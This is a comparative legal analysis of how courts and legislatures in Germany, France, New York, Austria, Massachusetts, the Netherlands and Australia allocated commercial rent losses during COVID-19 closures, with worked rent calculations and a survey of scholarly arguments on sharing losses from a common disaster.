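The case for adjustment is weaker if the parties signed after the trouble had started, because a party cannot rely on section 313 when a danger it could foresee comes true. The Düsseldorf appeal court applied this rule to a lease whose parties had made rent agreements during the pandemic, and found that they could have foreseen further restrictions. Marcus Smith had suggested something similar about contracts signed after the Brexit referendum.

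The Düsseldorf decision came up again in LG München I's *Wegfall der Geschäftsgrundlage für mietvertragliche Überlassung von Software aufgrund von Sanktionen* (2023), a judgment of the Munich I Regional Court about antivirus software. An IT reseller had won two public tenders with the products of a Russian-owned manufacturer. It obtained the software from a German distributor under two contracts, dated 15 February and 2 March 2022, with terms of two and four years, and paid the full price in advance. On 8 April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned public contracts above a certain value with Russian-owned suppliers. From 11 October the ban also applied to contracts that public bodies had already signed.

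The sanctions barred public customers from performing these contracts but did not make the software itself unlawful to use. The reseller could not supply the software to anyone else because the contracts named those customers. The LG München I treated the time-limited supply of software as a lease, with the reseller as tenant, and followed the Bundesgerichtshof's reasoning step by step. It found no defect in the software, because the ban concerned the reseller's business with public bodies. It also found that the war, like the pandemic, had led to a far-reaching crisis, and that the sanctions went beyond the ordinary use risk.

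The distributor objected that the sanctions had been foreseeable. On 15 February an attack was close, and by 2 March the invasion was under way. The court replied that nobody could have foreseen a ban on performing contracts that public bodies had already signed. It distinguished the Düsseldorf case because the reseller and the distributor had made no new agreement after the ban. Foreseeability depends here on how one describes the event. Any buyer of Russian software in March 2022 could have expected further sanctions against Russia, but few could have predicted this ban. The court described the event narrowly and the reseller won, unlike the tenant in the Canary Wharf case, where the judge had used a broad description.

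The judge, sitting alone, found it unreasonable on the facts to hold the reseller to the full price. The judge considered what the reseller had paid, its settlements with its customers, its inability to sell the software elsewhere and the distributor's chances of recovering its own loss from its supplier. The judge then set the amount of the adjustment by following the usual practice of courts, which, according to a leading commentary, is to split the loss in half. Courts could therefore still halve the loss after 2022, provided they had first looked at the individual case.

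The reseller recovered less than a third of its loss, however. It had paid €458,443.59 for the period after 10 October 2022 and had received settlements for that period, which the court put at €126,186.73. The court halved the payment and then deducted all the settlement money, leaving €103,035.06. It reasoned that the reseller could reasonably be expected to keep to the contract to the extent that the settlements had covered its loss. If the court had deducted the settlements first and halved the remainder, the reseller would have received about €166,000.

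## How other courts and legislatures treated the same closures (2020–2023)

German judges wanted to see a tenant's accounts before lowering its rent. Courts elsewhere rarely asked for as much evidence in cases about similar closures that spring. Tenants in France and New York owed the full rent. Austrian tenants owed nothing for the weeks when customers could not come in, and the Dutch Supreme Court set out a formula that needs only a few figures.

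### Full rent in France and New York

By 2022 about thirty appeals over lockdown rent had reached the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. According to Osborne Clarke's *Covid 19 lockdowns & commercial rents* (2022), the judges chose three to decide first, and landlords won all three on 30 June 2022.

In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-20.190* (2022), the tenant, Action France, had rented a supermarket in 2017 to sell mainly non-food goods. From 17 March to 10 May 2020 the government barred shops it considered non-essential from admitting the public. Action France told its landlord that it was suspending the rent. On 2 June the landlord seized money from Action France's bank accounts to cover rent for the whole second quarter, and the Paris appeal court upheld the seizure for €28,233.69.

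Article 1722 of the French Civil Code gives a tenant relief when the leased property is lost. The tenant Action France argued that a ban on using its shop was a temporary loss. The judges rejected this argument, holding that the ban was general and temporary, was meant only to protect public health, and had no direct link with the use agreed in the lease. They also held that the landlord had delivered the premises, because the tenant had them throughout and admitted that the state alone had caused the closure.

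Action France, the tenant, also relied on force majeure, the rule that excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. But its only relevant obligation was to pay, and it could do so. The judges held that force majeure does not excuse a party because it could not enjoy what it was paying for. They also rejected the tenant's claim that the landlord had acted in bad faith, because the landlord had offered to postpone the April rent.

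The statement that the ban had no direct link with the agreed use is hard to accept, because the government chose which shops to close by what they sold, and the lease limited what Action France could sell. The judges were more convincing when they said that nothing had happened to the building. The Bundesgerichtshof had relied on much the same point to hold that a closure is not a defect, but German tenants could still ask for an adjustment under section 313. Action France made no comparable request to the French judges. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-21.867* (2022) repeated the June rule in November.

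Gap leased two New York stores at 59th Street and Lexington Avenue, a Gap and a Banana Republic, from 2005 until the end of January 2021. On 17 March 2020, five days before the state's closure order took effect, Gap decided to shut all its North American stores. The next month it stopped paying rent on all of them. Shops could offer kerbside collection from 8 June and admit customers at half capacity from 22 June. Gap reopened other Manhattan stores to shoppers but used these two only for collection, storage and online orders.

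In *The Gap Inc. v. Ponte Gadea New York LLC* (2021), Judge Laura Taylor Swain of the Southern District of New York ruled for the landlord without a trial. Under New York law, a tenant can rely on frustration of purpose only if a "wholly unforeseeable" event has made the contract valueless to the tenant. Gap's lease defined force majeure to include government controls in a public emergency, but the definition served only to give Gap more time to fix certain breaches other than non-payment. Swain concluded that the parties had foreseen emergency controls and had chosen not to let them affect the rent.

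Like the Canary Wharf judgment, this reasoning depends on a broad description of the event. The definition lists emergency controls alongside strikes and fuel shortages, and probably no one in 2005 read it as a warning that the state might close every clothes shop in the city. Swain had a better reason for the months after 8 June. Gap could trade and partly did, the landlord had promised nothing about foot traffic, and the evidence suggested a business decision to give up two weak stores. But that reason does not apply to the eleven weeks when the state prohibited the trade, so for those weeks her ruling on frustration depends on the definition.

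Gap tried three other arguments that tenants had used in Europe. It claimed a rent reduction under the clause on fire "or other casualty", but Swain held, like Master Dagnall in the English cases, that the clause covered only physical damage. Gap also said it had not received what it was paying for, but it still had the premises. Finally, it offered two former employees' sworn statements that it would not have signed the same lease had it foreseen the pandemic. Swain replied that a wrong prediction is not a legal mistake, and that there was no evidence of what the original landlord would have agreed to. German judges had simply assumed that honest parties would have provided for some adjustment.

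Other New York judges had been less sure. Swain cited one who thought a takeaway restaurant would probably succeed in arguing that the pandemic was a casualty, and another who refused to give a landlord judgment because the parties disputed what had been foreseeable. The appeal judges then sided with landlords. They rejected Gap's claims over another Manhattan store in *The GAP v 170 Broadway Retail* (New York Courts, 2021). *The COVID Executive Orders Requiring a Shutdown and Reopening Restrictions* (New York Appellate Digest, 2022) describes Gap's third defeat, in June 2022, when the judges again pointed to the kerbside trade and the partial reopening.

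### No rent during the closure in Austria and Massachusetts

Section 1104 of the Austrian Civil Code of 1811 has had its present wording since 1917. It covers leased property that nobody can use because of extraordinary events "such as fire, war or epidemic" (gesetzefinden.at, 2022, reproducing the text from a Constitutional Court decision). In that case, the landlord does not have to restore the property and the tenant does not have to pay rent. Austrian landlords therefore bear the risk of an epidemic unless the lease provides otherwise, whereas English judges left that risk with the tenant.

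Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (OGH), first applied the section to the pandemic in October 2021. In *3Ob78/21y* (2021), it confirmed that COVID-19 is an epidemic as the section uses the term, and that a ban on customers entering a shop makes the shop unusable.

The OGH's *3Ob184/21m* (2021) followed a month later. The tenant rented a nail and beauty studio in a Vienna shopping centre for €2,599.20 a month, and three lockdowns between March 2020 and February 2021 kept her customers out. The landlord demanded €13,003.83, arguing that the virus had not contaminated the unit and that the centre, with about 150 units, had stayed open for food and medicine. The judges held that the test is whether the premises can serve the agreed purpose, and that an epidemic can make them unusable through an official ban as well as through contamination. The open shops elsewhere in the centre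 did not help a tenant whose own studio was closed. She owed nothing for the lockdown days and had to pay only €3,363.60, for March 2021 and some unpaid running costs.

The number of people affected was part of the judges' reasoning. They described extraordinary events as ones that people cannot control and that always hit a wider group, so that nobody can generally expect compensation. Under their test, an obstacle falls outside the tenant's own sphere of risk if it would make the premises equally useless to any other tenant. The French judges had also stressed that the closures were general, but used this against the tenant.

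The Austrian test fits the case only if "any other tenant" means one who rented the premises for the same purpose. Taken literally, the phrase would include a pharmacist, who could have kept trading from the same unit.

Section 1104 is a default rule, so landlords can contract out of it. The nail studio's lease waived rent reductions under that section, with exceptions. The judges read the clause as making two separate exceptions, one for gross fault by the landlord and one for serious and provable harm to the tenant. The second exception covered the studio, so the waiver did not apply. The appeal court had said that a complete waiver would be unfair unless the landlord gave something in return, such as an especially low rent. The OGH left that question open, so a better drafted waiver may still succeed.

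The studio's owner had also received about €3,000 from the state towards her fixed costs. The landlord wanted that money, but the judges let the owner keep it because the subsidy scheme was meant to help the business and required it to cut its costs, including by claiming any rent reduction it was due. This left the state paying for rent that tenants did not owe. Parliament responded in 2021 with a law to recover such payments. The law waived recovery below a certain level of subsidy, which one member said would avoid proceedings in tens of thousands of cases.

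The rule becomes harder to apply when a tenant can still trade a little. In the OGH's *1Ob181/22g* (2023), the tenant leased a Vienna restaurant that relied mainly on tourists. It tried takeaway in April 2020, had sales of €120 to €130 a day, lost money and stopped. For November and December 2020, the state paid it €27,000 in turnover compensation, compared with sales of about €46,000 in the same months of 2019. The tenant ended the lease and asked for its €7,540 deposit back, while the landlord claimed unpaid rent.

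The judges held that the restaurant had been partly usable while the takeaway ran, whether or not the takeaway made money, because opening it was a business decision. An ordinary tenant would have owed a proportionate share of the rent. But this tenant had leased a going business with its equipment and customers, and the Code allows no partial reduction for such a lease if it lasts more than a year, so the tenant owed full rent for the weeks it ran the takeaway. It owed nothing for the first half of May 2020, when it had given up on takeaway.

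The appeal court had warned that this would leave a tenant that tried to trade worse off than one that stayed shut. The OGH was not persuaded, but the objection is a good one, because the restaurant would have paid no rent for April if it had stayed shut and then shown that takeaway was bound to lose money.

The turnover compensation also counted against the restaurant. Under the OGH's summary *RS0134341* (2023), premises are not wholly unusable for any period in which the tenant received such compensation, and the judges followed this point again in 2024. The restaurant got back €1,536 of its deposit.

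American tenants had no statute like section 1104, but one Massachusetts judge reached a similar result through frustration of purpose. Caffé Nero had a 15-year lease on Newbury Street in Boston that, according to the property newspaper NEREJ, let it use the premises only as one of its own cafés. The landlord sued for unpaid rent, and on 8 February 2021 Judge Kenneth Salinger ruled for the tenant in *UMNV 205–207 Newbury v Caffé Nero*. The decision, as quoted by JD Supra, held that the duty to pay was "discharged" while the café could not serve customers inside, at least from 24 March to 22 June 2020. Holland & Knight (2021) note that the judge relied on frustration of purpose and did not find performance impossible.

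The lease continued, but the café owed no rent for the period of the ban. Master Dagnall refused to recognise this kind of temporary frustration in London ten weeks later. The lease also permitted only one use, which made the purpose both sides had in mind easy to identify. Gap, by contrast, had sold clothes by kerbside collection from the stores it said were useless.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *COVID-19 and Frustration of Purpose* (2021), knew of no American ruling in the pandemic before the Massachusetts decision that had excused rent for frustration of purpose. A trial judge made that decision, so other Massachusetts judges did not have to follow it. The New York tenants lost both in the lower court and on appeal.

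### Rent in proportion to lost trade

Several courts and governments looked for an outcome between full rent and no rent by trying to measure how much use or trade the tenant had lost. A bankruptcy court in Chicago made an early attempt in June 2020. The Illinois governor's order barred the Hitz Restaurant Group from serving customers at its tables but still allowed takeaway and delivery. The restaurant's lease had a force majeure clause that excused performance when government orders prevented it. The law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *Bankruptcy Court Holds COVID-19 Triggers Force Majeure Clause in Lease* (2020) that, unlike many such clauses, this one did not exclude rent from the obligations it could excuse.

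Judge Cassling wanted to cut the rent in line with the restaurant's reduced ability to earn money. The kitchen took up about 25% of the floor, so he set the rent at 25% of the full amount. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Force Majeure Clause Cut an Illinois Debtor’s Rent by 75%*, he took the figure from the tenant's own estimate. He ordered the tenant to pay all of the March rent and a quarter of the rent for April, May and June by 16 June.

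Floor space is a poor measure of earning power, since a restaurant may cook all its meals in a kitchen that fills a quarter of the building. But using floor space meant that nobody had to audit the restaurant's sales. The landlord gained little from the order because the tenant apparently did not pay even the reduced rent, according to Pillsbury's *COVID-19 Executive Order Triggers Lease’s Force Majeure Clause*. A week after the deadline, the judge lifted the bankruptcy protection that had kept the landlord from acting against the tenant.

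The force majeure clause in Hitz's lease excused the tenant from its obligations generally, including rent. The clause in Gap's lease gave the tenant extra time for a few duties other than rent, and the judge used it against Gap as evidence that the parties had foreseen the closure.

The Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) went furthest in giving landlords and tenants a method they could use themselves. The case involved the brewer Heineken, which lets about 130 buildings it owns to cafés and restaurants and sublets about 600 others to them. The state closed cafés and restaurants from 15 March to 1 June 2020. Heineken waived its tenants' rent for April and May and asked its own landlords to waive one of those months. One landlord refused and sued when Heineken withheld the rent. The judge in Roermond asked the Supreme Court how to treat the closures, and it answered on 24 December 2021. Amiel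 and Moosa (2022) published the ruling with a commentary.

Dutch judges may alter a contract under article 6:258 of the Civil Code if unforeseen circumstances mean that one side cannot fairly expect it to continue unchanged. The Supreme Court held that leases signed before 15 March 2020 had not taken account of the closures, unless concrete evidence showed otherwise. Common clauses were not enough, even those that ruled out rent reductions for defects or made the tenant responsible for permits. The rule covered businesses that depend on visits from the public, including those that stayed open but lost most of their customers because of the government's measures. For later leases, judges had to decide case by case. Like the German courts, the Dutch courts held that a closure was not a defect.

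The judges said they were providing a model for calculating the reduction because so many tenants were in this position. They started from the view that the loss normally fell within neither side's sphere of risk, so the two should share equally whatever state aid had not already covered. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out the rent as a percentage of the tenant's total fixed costs.
2. Take the same percentage of the state's fixed-cost subsidy and subtract it from the rent.
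3. Work out the percentage fall in turnover, compared with a similar period before the pandemic.
4. Multiply the reduced rent by that percentage and then by 50%.

The result is the amount by which the rent falls:

**Reduction = (agreed rent − subsidy attributable to rent) × fall in turnover × 50%**

The ruling gives an example with a rent of €4,500, fixed costs of €25,000 and a subsidy of €10,000. Rent is 18% of the fixed costs, so €1,800 of the subsidy counts toward it, leaving €2,700 of rent. Turnover fell 80%, from €100,000 to €20,000. The rent reduction is €2,700 × 80% × 50%, which is €1,080, or 24% of the rent.

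A judge may depart from the equal split for reasons such as the type of landlord or tenant or the finances of either. In one later case the judge made the tenant bear 65% of the loss and the landlord 35%. VBK's *Corona en huurprijsvermindering* (2021) describes an earlier judgment, from January 2021, that also split the fall in turnover. A restaurant said it had lost 70% of its turnover, and the judge was willing to cut the rent by 35% if the restaurant proved the loss and showed that the state's measures had caused it.

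Less than three weeks after the Dutch ruling, the Bundesgerichtshof rejected the Dresden court's equal split. The Dutch court and the Bundesgerichtshof were closer than this suggests, because the Dutch formula accounts for lost turnover and state aid before it splits the loss equally, and the Dresden judges had failed to establish those facts. But a German tenant also has to show that paying the full rent would be unreasonable, which Dutch judges generally infer from the loss of trade.

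The formula is imperfect because it uses turnover rather than profit. Shops that sell less also buy less stock, and these savings vary, so two tenants with the same fall in turnover can suffer very different losses. A business that opened shortly before March 2020 also has no earlier period for comparison. These faults seem tolerable because a café owner and a landlord can apply the formula without lawyers. The judges said they intended it to help parties reach agreement as well as to guide courts.

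Australian governments had adopted a similar method by 7 April 2020, when the prime minister and the state and territory leaders agreed a mandatory code of conduct for commercial leases. The states and territories then put it into law in their own ways. The code protected tenants with a turnover of up to A$50 million that qualified for the federal wage subsidy, which for businesses of that size generally required a 30% fall in turnover. Landlords had to offer relief in proportion to the tenant's lost trade, at least half of it as a waiver and the rest as a deferral that the tenant could repay over two years or more. A tenant that lost 60% of its turnover would therefore pay 40% of its rent at the time, and the landlord would waive at least another 30%.

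### One shop under each rule

The Saxon clothes shop can be used to compare these rules in euros. Its rent for April 2020 was €7,854, or €261.80 a day, and it was shut for 19 of the 30 days. The table's Dutch and Australian figures are based on an assumed 60% fall in turnover for the month. The Dutch figure is also based on an assumed €1,000 of state subsidy attributable to the rent, which gives a reduction of (€7,854 − €1,000) × 60% × 50%, or €2,056.20. The Illinois figure is based on the assumption that a quarter of the floor remained usable on the closed days.

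| Rule | Rent due for April 2020 | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| England and France | €7,854.00 | The landlord proves the lease and the unpaid rent |
| New York | €7,854.00 | To pay less, the tenant would have to prove that the closure was wholly unforeseeable and made the lease valueless |
| Netherlands | €5,797.80 | The tenant's turnover before and during the closure, its fixed costs and its subsidy |
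| Australia | €5,497.80, of which €2,356.20 can wait | The tenant's fall in turnover and its right to the wage subsidy |
| Equal split for closed days (Dresden, overturned) | €5,366.90 | The rent and the number of closed days |
| Illinois, under a clause like Hitz's | €4,123.35 | That the clause covers rent, and how much of the floor was usable |
| Austria | €2,879.80 | That the ban left the tenant no use of the shop |
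| Massachusetts, under the Caffé Nero ruling | €2,879.80 | That the closure defeated the purpose both sides had for the premises |
| Germany since January 2022 | No fixed sum | The tenant proves its losses, its efforts to limit them and any state aid |

The highest and lowest figures differ by €4,974.20, the whole rent for the closed days. The rules that produce those two figures require little evidence about the tenant's finances, while the rules in between require more, except for the Dresden split.

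The Dutch and Dresden figures are close because halving the rent for closed days amounts to the Dutch formula with the share of days closed in place of the share of turnover lost. If the shop had received no subsidy and had lost turnover in exact proportion to its closed days (19 out of 30, or about 63%), the two methods would have given the same result. The Dresden method is inaccurate for shops whose turnover did not fall in proportion to the days they were closed.

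The order of the steps also affects the rent. The Dutch formula subtracts the subsidy before it multiplies, so €1,000 of state aid raises this tenant's rent by only €300. If a judge halved first and then subtracted the whole subsidy, as the Munich court did with the settlements in the software case, the reduction would fall to €1,356.20 and the tenant would owe €6,497.80.

The Austrian figure also depends on the kind of aid. If the €1,000 is a contribution to fixed costs, the tenant keeps its rent-free days, though the state may ask for some of the money back. If the €1,000 is turnover compensation, the shop counts as partly usable, and the tenant owes some rent for the closed days too.

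The rent due under the Austrian rule does not otherwise depend on how much the tenant actually lost. Suppose the shop's customers had come back after 19 April and made most of the purchases they had put off, so that turnover for the month fell by only 20%. The Dutch tenant, with the same subsidy, would owe €7,168.60, while the Austrian tenant would still owe €2,879.80.

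## The dispute over whether a shared disaster should change who bears the loss (2020–2024)

The Dresden court's equal split for the Saxon clothes shop rested on the idea, shared by many German judges and scholars, that two parties should halve a loss neither of them caused. The Federal Court of Justice rejected a flat half, but scholars kept debating the idea because it applies to far more than shop rents. If it is right, a loss that hits everyone at once should be divided differently from the same loss when it hits a single contract.

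### The argument for half

Commenting on the Federal Court's judgment in 2022, the German jurists Finkenauer and Stahl wrote that they could see no standard other than an equal split for a common danger of this kind. Some judges had also split losses equally in cases that didn't involve shops. The appeal court in Cologne halved the price of a hotel booking for a trade fair that did not go ahead, and the regional court in Essen let a couple recover half of what they had paid for a wedding venue.

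Supporters of splitting the loss equally start from Kegel's 1953 complaint that the ordinary rules put an accidental loss wholly on one side. They think a landlord and tenant would accept that for a burst pipe, but would have agreed to share the loss from an upheaval of the whole society. Splitting the loss also has an economic advantage, because two firms that each lose €4,000 are less likely to fail than one firm that loses €8,000.

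They could also cite older judgments of the Federal Court. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, a customer called off a package trip to Prague, and the tour operator owed cancellation charges to the hotel. The court let the operator recover half of the charges from the customer. In another case, a German brewery could not deliver beer to an Iranian importer because Iran's new government had banned alcohol after the 1979 revolution. The court ordered the brewery to pay the importer half the profit he would have made.

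Schmidt thinks both judgments lack a convincing reason, because each made one party pay without getting anything in return. His objection is stronger for the trip than for the beer, because the brewery had promised the beer to settle a claim over faulty goods, so the importer had already given something up for it. Schmidt prefers a decision of the Karlsruhe appeal court that an organiser owed nothing to musicians hired for a carnival party that lost its hall because of the Gulf War. The Dresden judges had cited this decision as if it supported an equal split.

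### Narrow and wide risk

Splitting the rent in half looks neutral only if one ignores everything but the rent. Schmidt therefore distinguishes two senses of bearing a risk. The narrow sense covers only what the parties exchange, such as the use of a window and its price. The wide sense covers everything each side hoped to gain or stands to lose through the contract.

His example is a window hired to watch a procession that never takes place. The hirer need not pay, so the owner bears the whole risk in the narrow sense. In the wide sense both lose, because the hirer misses the procession, gets no refund on his train ticket to the capital, and loses the fee for any newspaper report he had planned to sell on it.

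Schmidt finds the same pattern throughout ordinary contract law. If lightning kills a cow after its sale but before delivery, the buyer owes nothing and the seller bears the loss of the cow. But the buyer has to get milk elsewhere, and may owe damages to a butcher to whom he had promised the meat. Each side bears the losses that arise on its own side, even though the law does not split the price.

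A closed shop fits this pattern if the tenant pays no rent, since the landlord loses the rent and the tenant loses its trade. If the tenant pays in full, it bears both losses and the landlord bears none. Under a half-rent rule, the tenant loses all its trade and also pays half the expected rent for premises that neither of them can use. Schmidt concludes that halving the rent divides the loss unevenly.

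Suppose a shop earns €12,000 a month after all its costs except rent, pays €8,000 in rent and keeps €4,000. The law then closes it for a month, and its other costs stop.

| Rent for the closed month | Landlord's loss | Tenant's loss |
|---|---|---|
| €8,000 (full) | €0 | €12,000 |
| €4,000 (half) | €4,000 | €8,000 |
| €2,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| €0 | €8,000 | €4,000 |

The total loss is €12,000 however much rent the tenant pays. Paying half the rent does not split that loss equally here, and would do so only if the tenant normally made no profit. If wages and other costs continued during the closure, half rent would be even harder on the tenant. Schmidt is therefore right that half rent favours the landlord. But paying no rent does not split the loss equally either, since the landlord then loses twice as much as the tenant in this example. Under his scheme, each side bears its own losses,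 whatever their size.

He would not want a judge to correct that. A judge who aimed at equal losses would have to make the landlord share the tenant's lost turnover, and contract law would become a system of public burden-sharing. He makes the same objection to those who favour splitting the rent in half, because they treat landlord and tenant as partners in a common danger but divide only the rent. They also leave out gym owners, who had to refund their members' fees in full although the pandemic hurt them no less than it hurt shopkeepers.

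Schmidt thinks only some closed tenants should stop paying rent. The landlord shares the risk only if it made the tenant's purpose its own, usually by setting a rent that reflected the expected trade. If a lease allows any commercial use and the tenant chose to open a hair salon, the landlord had no part in that choice, and the tenant could still use the room as an office, a warehouse or a snack bar. To test whether the landlord shares the risk, Schmidt asks what it could have charged for the same shop and the same use during the lockdown. It would have been far less, just as a room with a view of a procession route is worth less without the procession.

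In his view, the early German judges had understood this. During the First World War, the Reichsgericht freed the tenant of a shop on the North Sea island of Borkum from paying rent after a ban kept summer visitors away, even though the ban was not aimed at the shop.

Lost use is hard to measure because few premises became completely useless. A closed amusement arcade still stored its machines, restaurants delivered meals, and every tenant kept a place to reopen. Some customers also later made the purchases they had put off. Schmidt accepts that courts will need rules of thumb to measure the lost use. If lost turnover is a fair measure, his approach amounts to the Dutch Supreme Court's formula without its final halving. The tenant in the Dutch court's example would then save €2,160 a month instead of €1,080.

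Schmidt also questions whether courts should deduct state aid, as the Federal Court and the Dutch court do. If the state meant to replace the tenant's lost trade, the aid covers a loss in the broad sense. A court that then raises the rent because of the aid passes public money to the landlord. A government may want that result, but he thinks it should choose it openly. Austria's Supreme Court took a similar view when it let the nail studio keep its subsidy.

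### Who could have prevented or insured the loss

The standard account in the economics of law comes from a 1977 article by Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield. *Excuse 2.0* (Givati, Kaplan and Listokin, 2024) summarises its rule: the loss from an unforeseen event should fall on the superior risk bearer, meaning the party better able to avoid, limit or insure against it. Sensible parties would have agreed to this themselves, because that party would charge less to take the risk. A landlord can maintain the wiring and insure the building, so it should bear the risk of fire. A tenant should bear the risk of stocking clothes that nobody wants.

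The rule gives much less guidance in a pandemic. Neither party could have prevented COVID-19, and insurance works badly when every policyholder claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance of closing in any year and a loss of €10,000 if it does. If the closures have separate causes, about ten shops claim each year, very rarely more than 20, and a premium of a little over €100 per shop covers the claims. Suppose instead that a single event, also with a 1% chance each year, closes all 1,000 shops. The average loss is the same, but when the event happens the insurer owes €10 million, about a hundred years' worth of premiums.

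This is a common shock, a single event that hits many actors at once, so their losses cannot be averaged out. Givati and colleagues say that private insurers generally exclude global pandemics because covering them would quickly make the insurers insolvent. The exclusion was not complete, since Cine-UK's landlord had limited disease cover.

What remains of the Posner and Rosenfield rule can support placing the loss on either the landlord or the tenant. The tenant can limit the loss by selling online or offering takeaway food, which the landlord cannot do for it. Schmidt thinks a landlord can better absorb such losses because it plans over a longer period and can build up reserves. In the English rent cases, however, Master Dagnall repeatedly noted that tenants could insure their own turnover, and a cinema chain may have more money than the fund that owns the building. A judge applying the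 rule would have to compare the two parties' finances case by case, and might still find no clear answer.

Givati and colleagues conclude from this that vague law is useful in an economy-wide crisis because it pushes the parties to share the loss. Suppose a landlord claims $8,000 in rent and each side would spend $1,000 on a lawsuit. If each side is equally likely to win, the landlord expects to gain $3,000 by suing and the tenant expects to lose $5,000, so both do better by settling for about half the rent. If the landlord has a 90% chance of winning, it expects $6,200 after costs and will not settle for less.

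The settlement also reflects who is weaker. A tenant close to bankruptcy has little to lose by going to court, so its landlord offers better terms to recover something, and no official needs to see anyone's accounts. Givati and colleagues think this happened in the United States, where nearly half the retailers in one survey obtained rent reductions early in the pandemic. In the 24 states with figures, new contract cases in state courts fell by about 39% in 2020.

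The theory explains how sharing could arise, but these figures are weak evidence that it arose for this reason. Contract cases in federal courts stayed level, and Givati and colleagues do not claim that vague law reduced lawsuits. English landlords also gave up rent, although *Panalpina* had made them almost certain to win. Uncertainty probably made some settlements more generous, but landlords and tenants could settle without it.

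### Harm to people outside the contract

A contract can also affect people who never signed it. Hoffman and Hwang argue in *The Social Cost of Contract* (2021) that American courts have occasionally released a party from a contract because performing it had become dangerous to the public.

Their main example is *Hanford v. Connecticut Fair Association*. Walter Hanford had agreed to supply the babies for a baby show in September 1916, during a polio epidemic. The association broke the contract, allegedly to avoid spreading the disease, and Hanford sued. Although performance was possible and the association's duty to pay was "absolute and unqualified", the court refused to award damages for breach of a contract whose performance endangered public health. Hanford could still recover if he proved that gathering the babies posed no such danger.

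This differs from frustration because the court considers harm to the public, not to either party. A clause that puts the risk of an epidemic on one side therefore cannot remove the defence, though it would normally decide a frustration case.

Hoffman and Hwang are particularly concerned about non-refundable deposits. A couple who will lose their deposit have a reason to hold the wedding, even if it infects the guests. Hoffman and Hwang also found law graduates discussing online how to keep their temperature down to avoid losing the fee for an exam that barred anyone with a fever. Refunds would weaken these incentives, but Hoffman and Hwang acknowledge that they can also have the opposite effect, since a university that must return money when it moves classes online has a reason to keep teaching in person. They think pressure from students who have paid would usually be stronger.

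The weak point is who decides that performance is dangerous. Judge Beach, who dissented in the baby-show case, thought medical officials should decide this in advance, rather than a jury afterwards. Hoffman and Hwang also found few similar cases, and some that went the other way, so they call their predictions uncertain.

The argument has limited force for closed shops, because paying rent does not spread the disease and the closure orders had already kept customers away. It has more force for the months when shops and cinemas could lawfully open but the disease was still spreading, because a tenant that owes full rent has a reason to reopen sooner. Even then, a judge would have to weigh that pressure against the harm to the landlord, with little evidence about either.

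In *When Contract's Basic Assumptions Fail* (2021), Dagan and Somech justify release on the ground that contract law should help people carry out their own plans. If an assumption that both sides took for granted proves false, they argue, the contract no longer reflects either side's plan. A party that insists on enforcement is then trying to get more from the deal than the two sides planned.

They test this on contracts to build industrial machines during the pandemic. If demand collapses and the buyer no longer wants its machine, no shared assumption has failed, because the machine's value to the buyer was the buyer's own concern. If the state bans the factory from operating, a shared assumption has failed, because both sides assumed the maker could lawfully build the machine. A rule that only makes production more expensive does not defeat a shared assumption, because the parties share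 none about each other's profits.

On this approach, it does not matter how many factories the state closes. The approach is harder to apply to leases. A tenant can say that both sides assumed the shop could lawfully open, while a landlord can answer that its part of the plan was to provide a building, which it did. This is the familiar disagreement about whether the landlord sold the use of a shop or only the space.

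### The case for certainty

Johnston (2025), in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, defends the strict approach. He reports that American courts rarely released anyone because of pandemic restrictions, and did so only under force majeure clauses. The claim about force majeure clauses is too strong, since the Massachusetts judge who excused Caffé Nero relied on frustration of purpose, but few tenants won that way.

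Johnston argues that a rule of no excuse is probably efficient. People make contracts for future performance partly to get rid of a risk and partly so that they can invest in reliance on the other side. Both benefits shrink if a court may later release the other side. A strict rule also saves the cost of arguing over excuses and gives neither party a reason to threaten a lawsuit as a bargaining tactic. Canary Wharf relied on its lease with the medicines agency when it built and financed the agency's offices. Other landlords hold buildings for investment funds, whose investors may include pension savers.

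Mass discharge moves the loss to these people. A decision that is harmless in one lease can be ruinous when courts repeat it in all of a landlord's leases. For example, a landlord might have 100 shops, each paying €8,000 a month, and owe its bank €500,000 a month. It collects €800,000, so it can still pay the bank if it loses the rent from one shop, or even 30. If courts halve every rent in the same month, it collects €400,000 and cannot pay.

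Enforcing every lease does not remove the loss either. Tenants without customers may go bankrupt, and the landlord then has unpaid rent and empty shops. Whether full or reduced rent causes more failures depends on each side's reserves and debts, which the leases do not show. The spillover argument therefore supports landlords in some markets and tenants in others.

A shared disaster can even favour stricter enforcement. After the 2008 financial crisis, investors who had bought bundles of mortgage loans sued the sponsors who had promised that the loans were sound. The American scholar Emily Strauss found that judges granted the investors an unusual remedy. According to a review of her work in the online journal Jotwell, she argues that making the sponsors pay helped restore investors' confidence and so the wider economy.

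Replying to Hoffman and Hwang, Casey and Niblett (2021) argue in *The Limits of Public Contract Law* that courts have too little information to make public policy one contract at a time, and will upset arrangements parties had made to divide the known risks of a crisis. Their argument is strongest where the parties did divide those risks, and much weaker for a 1999 lease whose standard clauses were written without a pandemic in mind.

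### What changes when many contracts fail together

Schmidt doubts that two parties should care whether an event disrupts only their contract or hundreds of thousands of others as well. Either way, he thinks, they want to protect their own interests, not form a community of mutual support. Commercial practice supports him, since parties who provide for extraordinary events usually suspend or adapt both sides' duties rather than split the losses.

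A partial answer to him is that a tenant accepts the use risk more readily if it can sublet, insure its turnover or move to another site, and a common shock can remove all these options together. The Westcliff tenant of 1916 could still look for a subtenant, but nobody wanted to take over a closed cinema in April 2020. Parties who had thought about a pandemic might therefore have written a different clause from parties who had thought only about one failing shop, which is a reason to doubt that a standard clause deals with pandemics. But this does not show which clause they would have chosen, and the clause they signed means the same whether one tenant or 10,000 have to close.

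The number of disputes can change what a clause is worth in practice. American lawyers now bring thousands of similar claims together before one federal judge or in mass arbitration. Hoffman and Hwang expected such proceedings to produce compromises, because nobody can examine every contract. The law firm Covington & Burling warned clients with insurance claims that those with better policy wording might receive no more than those with far weaker claims in a settlement of perhaps 100,000 claims. Mass proceedings can thus lead to something like an equal split even if no judge has held that the law requires one.

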